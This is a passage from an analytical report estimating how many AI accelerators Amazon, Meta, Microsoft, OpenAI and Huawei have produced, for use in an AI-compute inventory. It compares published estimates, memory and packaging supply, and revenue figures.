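Amazon's 1.4 million also includes chips from 2024, so it isn't directly comparable to Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that Trainium2 production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024. Dividing Morgan Stanley's forecast by four gives 275,000 chips for 2024, which brings the total for both years to nearly 1.4 million without using Amazon's disclosure.

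Packaging has an advantage over data centres as a basis for estimating chip numbers. Every Trainium2 needs it, so Morgan Stanley didn't have to guess what share of the chips belonged to Anthropic or sat in Indiana. Converting packaging volume into a chip count still requires knowing the design. SemiAnalysis describes a Trainium2 as two compute dies, each joined to two stacks of high-bandwidth memory by CoWoS, with a cheaper substrate connecting the two halves. An analyst who mistook each half for a complete chip would count twice as many chips as there are.

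But an earlier Morgan Stanley forecast, also based on packaging data, was far too low. Saleem's *NVIDIA’s 2U Air-Cooled MGX GB200 NVL2 Still Suffers From “Thermal Issues”* quotes the bank as expecting 400,000 Trainium2 chips in 2025, after 200,000 in 2024. The forecast probably dates from around October 2024, because Saleem also mentions the bank's view of AMD's reduced packaging orders, which Wallstreetcn's *What determines the direction of chip stocks?* (2024) covered on 25 October. The two years total 600,000 chips, less than half of what Amazon later disclosed.

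Morgan Stanley may have had the total number of Amazon chips about right but assigned too much of it to another Amazon chip, Inferentia 2.5. The bank started from Marvell's packaging orders at TSMC, which it expected to triple in 2025, and thought they would also cover 500,000–600,000 Inferentia 2.5 chips. The Amazon chips in that forecast add up to 900,000–1 million for 2025, fairly close to the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips it predicted a few months later. Orders may also have changed in the meantime, or some may never have gone through Marvell.

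Between October 2024 and February 2025, the forecast of 2025 production based on packaging data nearly tripled, from 400,000 chips. The later forecast was still made when the year had barely begun. It may have been accurate partly because errors cancelled out, such as TSMC packaging more chips than planned while some of them had yet to reach Amazon's data centres.

### The older chips

Amazon's disclosure covers only Trainium2. The company also has unknown numbers of first-generation Trainium chips and of Inferentia chips, which it designed to run trained models.

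Estimates for Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips other than Trainium2 are far apart. A SemiAnalysis chart implies that Amazon's suppliers made about 200,000 of them in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds that year, which leaves one million after subtracting about 300,000 Trainium2 chips. Omdia's breakdown isn't known, though, and it may have counted many more than 300,000 as Trainium2. Epoch AI has no model for the years before 2024, when it presumes volumes were low.

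As with Google's oldest TPUs, the gap affects estimates of total computing power less than it affects a count of chips. Trainium1 and Inferentia2 are rated at only about 30% of Trainium2's computing power, so even a million of them would provide less than a fifth of the combined computing power of Amazon's in-house chips, though they would make up about 40% of the chips.

### Trainium3 and the missing update

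Amazon gave no comparable number for Trainium3 when it reported in February. Amazon said the chip, which became generally available in December 2025, was running customers' work and that nearly all the supply would be committed by mid-2026. It has also written that Trainium3 only began shipping at the start of 2026. Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast included about 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025, but chips are packaged before they are delivered, so TSMC could have produced that many without Amazon having installed them. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its model and acknowledged that its total might therefore be too low.

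Amazon's later statements have mostly been about money. It first disclosed revenue from its in-house data-centre chips in February, at an annual rate of more than $10 billion, GeekWire reported. By July, Amazon (2026) was reporting more than $25 billion, along with commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI for several gigawatts of Trainium capacity, but its highlights did not include a new chip count. The revenue can't replace a chip count because it also covers Graviton, an ordinary processor, and Amazon earns it by renting chips out over several years.

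In October, Jassy told investors that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 2.25 million a year, including Nvidia's chips. AWS plans to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). If it installs one million of them a year and keeps up the same overall pace, that would leave about 1.25 million other accelerators a year, presumably almost all of them Trainium.

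This calculation is very rough because it combines a recent rate with a plan, and the two figures may not use the same unit. Nvidia's chief executive has counted the two dies in a Blackwell package as two GPUs. If AWS counted this way for its two million GPUs but not for the 14-second figure, the number left for Trainium would rise to about 1.75 million a year.

### Selling Trainium to other companies

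Until now, all Trainium chips have gone into AWS, but Amazon has moved towards selling them. In April 2026, Jassy wrote to shareholders that selling racks of Trainium to other companies was "quite possible". In June, Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips, said talks with potential buyers had begun and pointed to growing demand outside the United States for locally controlled computing power (ServerNews, *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД*, 2026). By the July earnings call, Jassy saw a "real chance" of outside sales (Chen, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, 2026).

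On 29 October he said sales would start in late 2027. Amazon named no buyer, price, volume or chip generation (Ehsan, 2026, *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*). According to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), the chips will go to customers' own data centres, at first as ready-to-use systems, and Amazon's engineers are already testing them in buildings AWS didn't design.

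Any count in H100-equivalents will depend heavily on the chip generation. Amazon plans to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). The first outside customers could therefore receive either chip, and mistaking 10,000 Trainium4s for Trainium3s would undercount computing power by as much as leaving out 90,000 Trainium3s.

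Once the sales begin, an analyst could estimate the number of chips sold from revenue, as with TPUs. TechSpot cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000–25,000 per Trainium3. At that price, $1 billion in revenue would correspond to 40,000–50,000 chips. But this would count only the chips Amazon sells. Jassy said the company would review the balance between outside sales and its own cloud "probably every year", so any estimate of the total based on chips sold would again depend on an uncertain share.

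## Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia: programmes with few published figures

Analysts could eventually check their Trainium estimates against Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million chips. Meta has been much vaguer about its in-house chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Its March blog post *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) puts the number deployed at "hundreds of thousands". Microsoft has given no number for its Maia chips, and neither has OpenAI for the chip it designed with Broadcom.

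Epoch AI believes all the chip families missing from its count, including these, probably add up to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### Six generations of MTIA

Meta develops MTIA with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures it. The first two generations are small, cheap chips for choosing which posts and ads to show people. The later ones are much closer to Nvidia's. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta engineers, gives the specifications for the first two. Those for the other four come from *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips*, published by Tom's Hardware. The H100-equivalents are based on an 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100.

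| Chip | Memory | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents per chip | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | 32–64 GB, ordinary | 102 | 0.05 | experimental, described in 2023 |
| MTIA 200 | 64–128 GB, ordinary | 354 | 0.18 | deployed at scale by mid-2025 |
| MTIA 300 | 216 GB HBM | 1,200 | 0.61 | in production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 | 288 GB HBM | 6,000 | 3.0 | lab tests finished by March 2026 |
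| MTIA 450 | 288 GB HBM | 7,000 | 3.5 | mass deployment due early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | 384–512 GB HBM | 10,000 | 5.1 | mass deployment due 2027 |

As of March, Meta had deployed only one of its four newer chips, the MTIA 300, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026) describes an internal memo, seen by Reuters, that scheduled the next chip, code-named Iris, for production in September after six weeks of testing without major problems. This schedule fits Broadcom's forecast for MTIA shipments, but neither company has said how many chips to expect.

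Meta's chips go by several names, so an analyst could easily count the same chips twice. The MTIA 100 and 200 were previously called the MTIA 1 and MTIA 2i. Iris is the fourth generation, so it is presumably the MTIA 400 rather than a separate product. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) identifies Arke as the MTIA 450, which Meta was still testing in September, but calls it the third generation, which is right only if the count starts at the MTIA 300. Astrid is probably the MTIA 500.

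### How many chips "hundreds of thousands" could be

Taken literally, the phrase covers anything from 200,000 to just under a million. The computing power depends even more on which chips Meta meant.

Meta's hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips were probably almost all from generations before the MTIA 300. Epoch AI infers this because Meta had only recently launched the MTIA 300. A newsroom post from the same month also suggests it, because Meta (2026) wrote that the hundreds of thousands of chips handle inference for ordinary content and ads, whereas the MTIA 300 is for training. Most of the older chips are presumably MTIA 200s, since Coburn and colleagues call the first generation experimental.

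| If every chip were an | 200,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 52,000 H100-equivalents |
| MTIA 200 | 36,000 | 179,000 |
| MTIA 300 | 121,000 | 606,000 |

The MTIA 200 row is the most realistic. Its highest figure is five times its lowest, but even the highest is under 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. A few MTIA 300s could raise the total somewhat. For example, if a tenth of a million chips were MTIA 300s and the rest were MTIA 200s, the total would be about 222,000 H100-equivalents.

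Meta's spending doesn't much narrow the range of 200,000 to a million chips, because it fits a total of 300,000 about as well as one of 800,000. Meta disclosed the $987 million it paid Broadcom in 2024 because Broadcom's Hock Tan was on Meta's board, so it could stop disclosing these payments if he left. Dividing the payment by 200,000 to a million chips gives a price of roughly $1,000–4,900 each, and most of those prices are believable. At $2,700, Epoch AI's median price for Google's TPU v5e, the money would buy about 366,000 chips. An MTIA 200 should cost less than a v5e because it has no HBM, which would raise that number. But Epoch AI notes that some of the money may not have gone on accelerators, which would lower it, and the 2024 payment doesn't cover chips Meta bought in other years.

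Coburn and colleagues give one hard number, the 1,700 servers in an initial sample that Meta checked for memory errors while deploying the MTIA 200. Each server has 24 of the chips, so the sample contained 40,800. That is a useful minimum for Meta's total, but a low one, since Meta was still adding servers at the time.

The conversion to H100-equivalents is also less reliable here than for TPUs. Meta found that a server with 24 MTIA 200s did about as much work as its server with eight GPUs, so three MTIA chips matched about one GPU. The standard conversion counts three MTIA 200s as only 0.54 of an H100. Meta's paper doesn't name the GPU, but if it was an H100, the conversion undervalues the MTIA 200 by almost half for Meta's recommendation models.

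The conversion probably overstates the chip's capability for large language models. Coburn and colleagues tested the chip on Llama 3 8B, a small model, and it generated text too slowly to meet Meta's requirements. The chip also lacks a fast network for splitting larger models between many chips. It would be a poor choice for the training runs that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict. Yet four of these servers come to about 17 H100-equivalents, just above the draft's monitoring threshold of 16, so an inventory that followed the draft would have to include them.

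### Why component counts miss the older chips

Nearly every leading accelerator needs HBM and advanced packaging, so either could be used to count chips in place of sales records. The MTIA 100 and 200 have no HBM. They use LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones, and a large amount of fast memory on the logic die. Meta chose this design to save money and power.

The chips probably don't need advanced packaging either, because each is a single logic die with no memory stacks for CoWoS to join to it. Coburn and colleagues give the size of each package but not the method TSMC used to make it.

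An analyst could look for unknown accelerators by subtracting the HBM stacks in every known chip from the total that memory makers produced. Even with exact production figures, this method would miss the MTIA 200, which uses no HBM. The same calculation with CoWoS capacity would miss it too. A count that matched every memory stack and every CoWoS package to a chip could therefore omit up to a million accelerators.

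The MTIA 200's die measures 25.6 by 16.4 millimetres, so around 130 fit on one wafer. If every die worked, a million chips would take fewer than 8,000 wafers. Spread over several years, those wafers would be hard to notice among the other products TSMC makes on the same 5-nanometre process.

From the MTIA 300 onwards, the chips do have HBM and combine several dies in one package. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an industry conference in August, lists two compute dies and eight HBM stacks in each MTIA 400. Analysts should therefore be able to detect the new generations by counting components.

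### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft entered this market in late 2023, and Epoch AI found little public information about how many first-generation Maia chips the company deployed. The second-generation Maia 200 came out in January 2026. Microsoft's *Maia 200* lists 216 GB of HBM and a TSMC 3-nanometre process. At launch, the chip was already running in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa, with a site near Phoenix to follow, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Introduces Maia 200, Its Most Powerful AI Chip Yet*.

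In August, Microsoft engineers Xu, Heddes and colleagues (2026) published *Maia 200*, a detailed technical description that reports an 8-bit speed of 5,072 trillion operations per second, making each chip equivalent to about 2.6 H100s. The chip uses CoWoS and six HBM stacks, and was already in production use by then. A full system has 6,144 chips, or about 15,700 H100-equivalents, but the number of systems isn't public. Ten would nearly match the highest realistic estimate for Meta's older chips.

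Unlike the MTIA 200, the Maia 200 would show up in both component counts, but it could be hard to identify there. The MTIA 300 has the same amount and type of memory, 216 GB of HBM, but only about a quarter of the Maia 200's 8-bit speed. If an analyst found enough unexplained HBM for 100,000 such chips, they would amount to 61,000 H100-equivalents if they were all MTIA 300s, or 256,000 if they were all Maia 200s.

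### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom in June 2026 and plans to deploy it "at gigawatt scale" over several generations. ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) says deployment would start by the end of the year, with Microsoft among the data-centre partners. Broadcom has begun shipping the chip, so it has reached production. The first shipments were probably small, because OpenAI was describing chips running in its labs at the end of August.

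Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists Jalapeño with 216 GB of HBM, a power rating of 700 watts and an 8-bit speed of 3,400 trillion operations per second, or 1.7 H100-equivalents. One gigawatt could power 1.4 million of these chips if they used all of it, or about 700,000 (1.2 million H100-equivalents) if cooling, networking and other equipment took half. That is several times more than all of Meta's older MTIA chips, but the deployment is still planned, and none of the announcements gives a date for the first full gigawatt.

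Jalapeño is also about four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, and the MTIA 450 and 500 are three times as fast. Four-bit arithmetic is useful for running finished models but may be too imprecise for training them. The usual H100-equivalent ignores this extra speed, which is reasonable for an agreement about training but would understate how many users such chips could serve.

### How safe the 10% estimate is

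Epoch AI gives three reasons for its estimate. It researched the companies individually, though it describes most of this research as "relatively limited and shallow". It considered industry estimates and the supply of HBM and CoWoS. Finally, it thinks it would have heard more about any other chip that had reached the scale of AMD's or Amazon's. None of these is a measurement, and Epoch AI gives no uncertainty interval for the estimate.

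Adding up the omitted chips gives a rough check on the estimate that they are under 10% of the world's stock. Epoch AI's tracked total was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so if the omitted chips were 10% of the stock, they would come to about 2.2 million. The MTIA chips account for at most about 180,000 of that. Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. Epoch AI doubts that it did, because Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory that year. Even if Intel met its target, its chips and Meta's would together make up only about a fifth of the 2.2 million. Microsoft and the chip start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova would have to account for most of the rest, and there is no published evidence that they had that many chips. The estimate of under 10% therefore looks right for the end of 2025, and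 the true share may well have been under 5%.

One weakness is that the evidence from HBM and CoWoS can't reveal chips like the MTIA 200. These are too slow to change the share of computing power much, but a million of them would make up almost 5% of the world total by number of chips. Another weakness is that Epoch AI's overview of omitted companies names no Chinese ones. Coburn and colleagues mention Alibaba among the companies developing their own AI chips, and foreign analysts would be less likely to hear about a large programme in China than about one in California.

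The share could also grow. One MTIA 400 has about as much computing power as 17 MTIA 200s, so 100,000 MTIA 400s would have more than all of Meta's older chips combined. In July, industry sources said Meta's purchases of AI chips could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's (Liu, 2026, *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*). They expected Qualcomm to be a key partner alongside Broadcom, with MediaTek also involved, so even a perfect breakdown of Broadcom's revenue might soon miss some of Meta's chips. Meta also planned to roughly double its total computing capacity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*), but much of that will be Nvidia and AMD hardware.

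Meta would still have needed about 730,000 MTIA 400s to reach the 10% limit with that chip alone, measured against the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the stock has kept doubling about every seven months, Meta would need around 2.4 million by the end of 2026. Amazon took about two years to deploy 1.4 million Trainium2s, so Meta almost certainly hasn't reached the limit in 2026. The limit is much less certain to hold in 2027, when the MTIA 450 and 500 are due and Jalapeño could reach large volumes.

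An error of up to 10% is tolerable in an estimate of the world's computing power, and the uncertainty about TPUs is larger. The error is a more serious problem for a baseline inventory. If an inventory omitted 2.2 million H100-equivalents, it would miss slightly more than all the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and enough computing power for nearly 140,000 clusters at the draft's monitoring threshold.

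Much of this gap would be easy to close, because the companies must already have the numbers. Coburn and colleagues report that Meta can update the software on every MTIA 200 within three hours in an emergency, or within one hour if it overrides its usual limits on restarting servers. To do that, Meta would almost certainly need a nearly complete list of the chips and their locations. Microsoft and OpenAI presumably keep similar lists. Any chips in China that Epoch AI has missed would be much harder to count.

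## Huawei's Ascend: rival estimates of output inside China

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei produced in 2025 run from 200,000 to 805,000. Huawei is a private company and doesn't publish the number. The low figure comes from the US Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls on Huawei, and the high one from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis.

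Huawei's main models in those two years were the 910B, which has one logic die, and the newer 910C, which has two in a single package. Epoch AI has collected estimates from the Financial Times, the Chinese technology outlet 36kr, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the Commerce Department, and used them to produce its own:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 200,000 910Bs | – |
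| 36kr | about 400,000 910Bs | – |
| Bernstein | 450,000 910Bs | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000, mostly 910Bs | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 910Cs |
| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 of all types |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |

Most of the 2024 estimates are close together, except the Financial Times's. The 2025 estimates differ much more. The highest ones agree, but Epoch AI's total is barely independent of SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI put the number of 910Cs at about 600,000 because it trusted SemiAnalysis's more detailed work over figures that had only appeared in the press. SemiAnalysis published its figure in September 2025, so part of it was a forecast.

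### What each number may be counting

Bloomberg's figure covers only the 910C. Adding Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 910Bs brings it to 650,000 Ascends, close to Bernstein's total of 700,000. The Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 is the outlier.

Some of the confusion may come from mixing up dies and finished chips. The 805,000 Ascends in the highest estimate contain about 1.46 million logic dies, because each 910C has two. Dies can also sit unused. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading foundry, to produce enough logic dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would finish far fewer chips because it lacked the memory. Counting dies at SMIC would therefore give a much higher number than counting finished chips. But this can't explain the low Financial Times figure, since a 910B has only one die.

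Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 covers only Ascends made entirely within China's supply chain. That can't be literally true, because nearly every Ascend needed HBM and Chinese companies made very little of it in 2025. The department may have meant chips with logic dies from SMIC, regardless of where their memory came from. Even then, its figure would be far below SemiAnalysis's estimate of what SMIC could make.

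Both sides have an interest in their estimates. The department wants to show that its export controls are working, and a low number supports that claim. SemiAnalysis argues for stricter controls on memory, and it presents its high number alongside the argument that Huawei depended on foreign parts.

The estimates also differ in their mix of models. By Epoch AI's figures, a 910B is worth about 0.35 of an H100 and a 910C about 0.78. SemiAnalysis counts only 15% more chips than Bernstein, but it includes more 910Cs, so its total is about 40% higher when measured in H100-equivalents (about 560,000 against 395,000).

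### A rough check against revenue

Huawei's reported revenue makes the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips hard to believe as a total. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, the company earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. That would be $37,500 per chip, well above the roughly $25,000 Nvidia averaged on its faster H100s and H200s. At 700,000 chips the price would be about $10,700, and at 805,000 about $9,300.

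The revenue may include servers and networking, which would raise the apparent price per chip, and Huawei presumably uses some Ascends in its own cloud without selling them. This check is therefore too rough to show whether 700,000 or 805,000 is closer to the true total, but that total was almost certainly several times 200,000.

### Parts from abroad

The best evidence about Ascend production comes from outside China, because Huawei got so many of the parts there.

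TSMC made many of the Ascend's logic dies. Epoch AI writes that in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, a stock they call its "die bank". Their count of finished chips implies that Huawei used about two million dies in 2024 and 2025 together. If a fifth of packages failed, it would have needed about 2.5 million, so the die bank could have supplied every Ascend from both years without any dies from SMIC.

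The memory came mostly from Samsung. The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China between those dates. They estimate that Samsung directly shipped 11.4 million stacks in total, out of 13 million from all suppliers.

Teardowns also support this account. Epoch AI reports that investigators who opened 910Cs found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown reliably shows where the parts in one chip came from, but it is poor evidence of how many other chips have the same parts, since a few samples could come from an unusual batch.

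### How many chips the memory could support

The memory stockpile limits how many 910Cs Huawei could have built with it. Each 910C has 128 GB of memory in eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if none went to other companies or were wasted.

Epoch AI uses the same stockpile to estimate how many 910Cs Huawei could still build in 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei's earlier chips, about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, contain 6.1 million stacks. If 20% of packages fail and their memory is lost, making those chips would have used about 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

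That last number is very sensitive to the assumptions because it is the difference between two large estimates. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it falls from 280,000 to 150,000. Raising the packaging failure rate from 20% to 30% has the same effect.

The 80% figure may be too high. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's estimates that Chinese chip suppliers had 46% of China's AI server market in 2025 and that chips designed by Chinese internet companies had another 20%. Even if Huawei had supplied the entire 46%, its share of the Chinese-designed chips would have been about 70%. But these are shares of a server market, and Huawei may have been better than its rivals at stockpiling memory.

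The memory stockpile is more useful for estimating the total number of 910Cs than any one year's output. If Huawei made 100,000 fewer in 2025 than Epoch AI thinks, it had enough memory left to make 100,000 more in 2026. The total stays at about 890,000, provided Huawei uses up the stock. A baseline inventory needs that total, and the year a chip was made doesn't matter much to an inspector.

### The estimate of 1.5 million for 2026

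Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It adds up the chips that each source of memory could support, rather than starting from wafers or revenue. The new Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR uses cheaper memory and is mainly for inference, while the 950DT has faster memory and is also suited to training.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
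|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | non-HBM memory, probably from China's CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from China's CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The four rows are based on very different kinds of evidence. The figure of 750,000 950PRs is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI thinks CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had enough capacity to supply the memory for them, which makes the target possible but doesn't show that Huawei met it.

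The 430,000 910Cs are the 280,000 from the stockpile calculation plus another 150,000. Epoch AI assumes that the HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, leaving enough older stock to make 150,000 more in 2026. Epoch AI assigns the leftover stock to the 910C because most of it is HBM2E, an older generation that doesn't fit the 950DT.

For the Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT was putting 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of the output from XMC, a much smaller maker. It allows five months between a wafer start and a finished chip, so most of the growth in 2026 comes too late for that year's Ascends. Without this delay, and without treating SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates, the estimate would be four times as high, at nearly a million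 950DTs.

The smuggling row is the weakest estimate in the table. Epoch AI took unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as a sign of smuggling, converted that revenue to memory at $15 per GB, and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative.

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The match gives the estimate some support, but half of it is a reported Huawei target, so the two numbers may partly come from the same plan.

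Huawei's revenue forecast suggests a somewhat lower number. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $8,000 per chip if it makes 1.5 million. But according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), a 950PR cost around 60,000 yuan (roughly $8,700) early in the year and more than 80,000 yuan later. At the lower price, 750,000 950PRs would bring in $6.5 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so 320,000 950DTs would add $6.4 billion. The total would be $12.9 billion, excluding any 910C sales.

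Large customers may pay less than these prices. The $12 billion reflected orders Huawei already had, and more may come. Some chips finished late in the year will bring in revenue only in 2027. Still, the revenue is hard to reconcile with the full 1.5 million chips in the same year.

SemiAnalysis had been much more pessimistic in September 2025, when Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year and CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. That is close to the table's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, but partly by coincidence, since a 950DT needs only four stacks, fewer than a 910C. Most of the gap between 300,000 and 1.5 million comes from the 950PR, which uses the kind of slower memory that SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models.

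### HBM with no named maker

By November 2026, it was still unclear who was making Huawei's HBM. Huawei sells the memory under its own names, and Tom's Hardware had earlier described it as a joint development with CXMT. But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei is shipping HBM without naming the source and that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes it in volume.

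If Chinese companies supplied no HBM, Epoch AI's total would fall to 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents. That assumption is probably too pessimistic. "In volume" is vague, and 240,000 950DTs need slightly under a million working stacks, about 7% of the number China stockpiled in 2024. CXMT could have made that many and still be a very small producer compared with Samsung.

Huawei may also have more foreign memory than the estimate allows for. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei told some customers its next flagship chip, the 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei reportedly asked some of these customers to find the memory themselves. The report relied on people in the trade, and both Korean companies say they follow the export rules. If the report is right, the total for 2026 could still be about 1.5 million,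 with smuggled HBM in place of Chinese HBM. An analyst who estimated the total from CXMT's output alone would then count too few chips.

The shortage is also weak evidence against the low estimates for 2025. If Huawei had made only 200,000 Ascends that year, it should have millions of memory stacks left. But those would be mostly HBM2E, which the newest chips can't use, so Huawei could be short of memory for those chips despite a large stockpile.

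CXMT's output may grow soon. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes early production runs of a more advanced generation of HBM, with mass production possible in 2027. Huawei will present its own HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February, but TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that nobody has established how close the design is to production.

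### What Huawei has said about sales and supply

Huawei said at its annual conference in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "supernodes", groups of chips that work as one computer (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026)). Huawei's 910C supernode, the CloudMatrix 384, links 384 chips, so 1,000 of them would contain 384,000 chips.

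This fits Epoch AI's estimate of about 650,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, since customers also use the chip in ordinary servers. It also fits most of the lower estimates, because even if Huawei had made only 250,000 by then, it could have made the other 134,000 in the first eight months of 2026.

Huawei's statements about the Ascend 950 are harder to reconcile. The keynote, reproduced in Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), described 950 supernodes as already in commercial use at scale. At the same conference, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists that 950PR supply was not very large and that systems built on the 950DT were still in testing, according to the transcript in ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). If Xu is right, Huawei may well miss its target of 750,000 950PRs, which make up half of Epoch AI's total.

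ifeng also mentions a cluster of 256,000 accelerators that is being set up and tested. If Huawei filled it with 950DTs by the end of the year, this one cluster would take 80% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects for all of China. Either the cluster is far from complete, or it contains other chips, or the estimate for the 950DT is too low. A satellite image of the site might help here, as it did with Amazon's campuses.

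Xu also said that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, according to the data Huawei can gather. Huxiu notes that Huawei gave no market share or method. Nvidia's legal sales in China are now so small that the claim would be true under almost any estimate of Ascend output. Its licensed H200 sales there brought in under $890 million in the quarter ending in July, less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. At $25,000 each, that is fewer than 36,000 chips, while even 200,000 Ascends a year would average 50,000 a quarter.

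Huawei's inability to make enough chips seems to be the one point everyone agrees on. Xu said supply was far below domestic demand and that Huawei had no plans for a broad expansion abroad. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, calls this a candid admission. Saying so also suits Huawei, which wants its suppliers to expand, and an analyst can't tell from a shortage whether Huawei made 800,000 chips or 1.5 million.

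### Why counting gets harder as the imports run out

Each foreign part passed through a company outside China that had a reason to record it. TSMC billed a customer for the wafers, and Samsung knows how many memory stacks it sold and when. Even the estimate of smuggled memory relied on monthly revenue filings from two distributors. Together, these records give a rough limit on how many Ascend chips Huawei could have built.

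That limit is disappearing. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last until about the middle of 2026, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the stockpiled HBM by the end of that year. After that, most of the logic will come from SMIC and most of the legal memory from CXMT and XMC. These suppliers, Huawei and nearly all of its customers are in China.

Foreign analysts can still study CXMT, but they have to guess how much of its output is HBM. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM takes up 8.6% of CXMT's wafer capacity in 2026. If the real share were three percentage points higher, CXMT would be making about a third more HBM, and outsiders would see little difference at the factory. Any count based on HBM would also miss the 950PR, as it would Meta's MTIA 200, because the 950PR's memory is closer to the ordinary kind that CXMT makes for many products.

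If customers buy their own memory, even Huawei won't have a purchase record for every stack. Its revenue per chip would also fall, which would distort any revenue-based count, as with Anthropic's TPU orders.

Huawei may also bring more of its chip production in-house. ChinaTechNews.com's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats claims that Huawei is building memory factories through a joint venture with SwaySure, a state-controlled company, and has effective control of at least 11 chip factories. Huawei denies this. If it did make its own memory, there would be no memory sale to record, and one company would hold the production data for both the memory and the AI chips.

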